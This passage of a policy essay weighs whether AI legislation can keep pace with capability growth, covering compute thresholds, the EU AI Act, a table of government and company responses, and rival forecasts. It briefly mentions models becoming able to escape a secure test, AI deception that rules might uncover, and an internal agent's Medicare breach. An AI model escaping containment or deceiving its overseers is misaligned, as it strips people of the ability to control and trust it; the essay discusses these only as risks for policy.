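Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat a benchmark as a measure of what AI can do in a laboratory. They are less reassuring about whether legislation can keep up with AI. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. If Congress passes nothing before the new session in January, it will have spent about the same amount of time on the package that began with the June draft.

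A model that can work alone for a hundred times as long is also not necessarily a hundred times more likely to cause a disaster. The risk might rise very little for years and then jump once models can do a particular thing, such as escape from a secure test. METR's rate can't be used to predict where such a threshold lies.

A law can remain useful as AI models improve. A duty to report a breach or hire an auditor, for example, applies to next year's model as well as this year's. Rules based on a fixed technical measure become outdated sooner. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but better methods could let a company build a dangerous model with fewer. The EU faced a larger version of this problem. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.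 The power to enforce those rules came more than five years after the proposal.

A response can also take less than two years. California's SB 53 took about nine months from introduction to signature, though it built on a bill vetoed the year before. An official who already has authority can act within days, as Frances Kelsey could with thalidomide, and OpenAI needed no legislation to shelve a model. The comparison is therefore best read as a reason to give somebody emergency powers in advance. If Congress creates those powers only once a model is plainly dangerous, they will probably come too late to deal with that model.

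### How the rival forecasts stand

The responses so far fall mostly on the side of disclosure and conditions on release.

| Response | Position in December 2026 | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | Disclosure, while it lasted |
| State laws such as SB 53 | Passed | Mainly disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Disclosure, with emergency power over development |
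| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August | Terms of release, risk management and disclosure |
| American chip controls | In force, with exceptions | Capabilities in China |
| China's export draft | Proposed | Transfers of technology abroad |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Later model released | Timing of release |
| Anthropic's internet suspension | Announced in October | Conditions of testing |
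| Local data-centre limits | Approved in November | Possibly capabilities, by limiting computing power |

Barnett was right that people would pay attention to AI. Voters, legislators and heads of government have all reacted to it even though it has caused no catastrophe, and the Medicare breach drew a national response even though it harmed no patients. A scenario in which society shrugs off AI incidents as it would an ordinary oil spill now looks much less plausible than it did in 2022.

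His expectation that rules would tighten as AI improved has been less accurate. Models kept improving throughout 2025, but Trump revoked Biden's order and tried to weaken state laws, and Australia abandoned its mandatory rules. Policy became stricter again in 2026, after a series of incidents and as elections approached. Governments seem to respond more to events and voters than to AI's capabilities, so a long period of quiet progress could bring very little regulation.

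Barnett's specific forecast, that the United States will adopt sensible rules for uncovering deception before 2035, is still open. The midpoint of his probability range is 75 per cent. If the chance is the same every year, that works out to about 12 per cent a year, or about 32 per cent over the first three years. The absence of such rules so far is therefore weak evidence against his forecast.

Pessimists were wrong to expect indifference, but those who expected rivalry and delay have a stronger case. No government has yet limited how capable its own companies' models may become, and the companies that paused a release kept developing AI. The Medicare agent was also an internal system. *AI 2027* places the greatest danger in such systems, and most of today's rules are weakest in covering them.

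Yudkowsky's claim that experts would dispute every sign has also held up. METR estimated in a November 2026 report that AI was roughly doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, which had removed important evidence from the report. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that time was running out, though he thought people could still stop the companies or the companies could stop themselves. Naam cites two economists who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz and Naam were discussing one of the most direct measurements yet of AI speeding up its own development, but it brought them no closer to agreeing on whether it was time to act.
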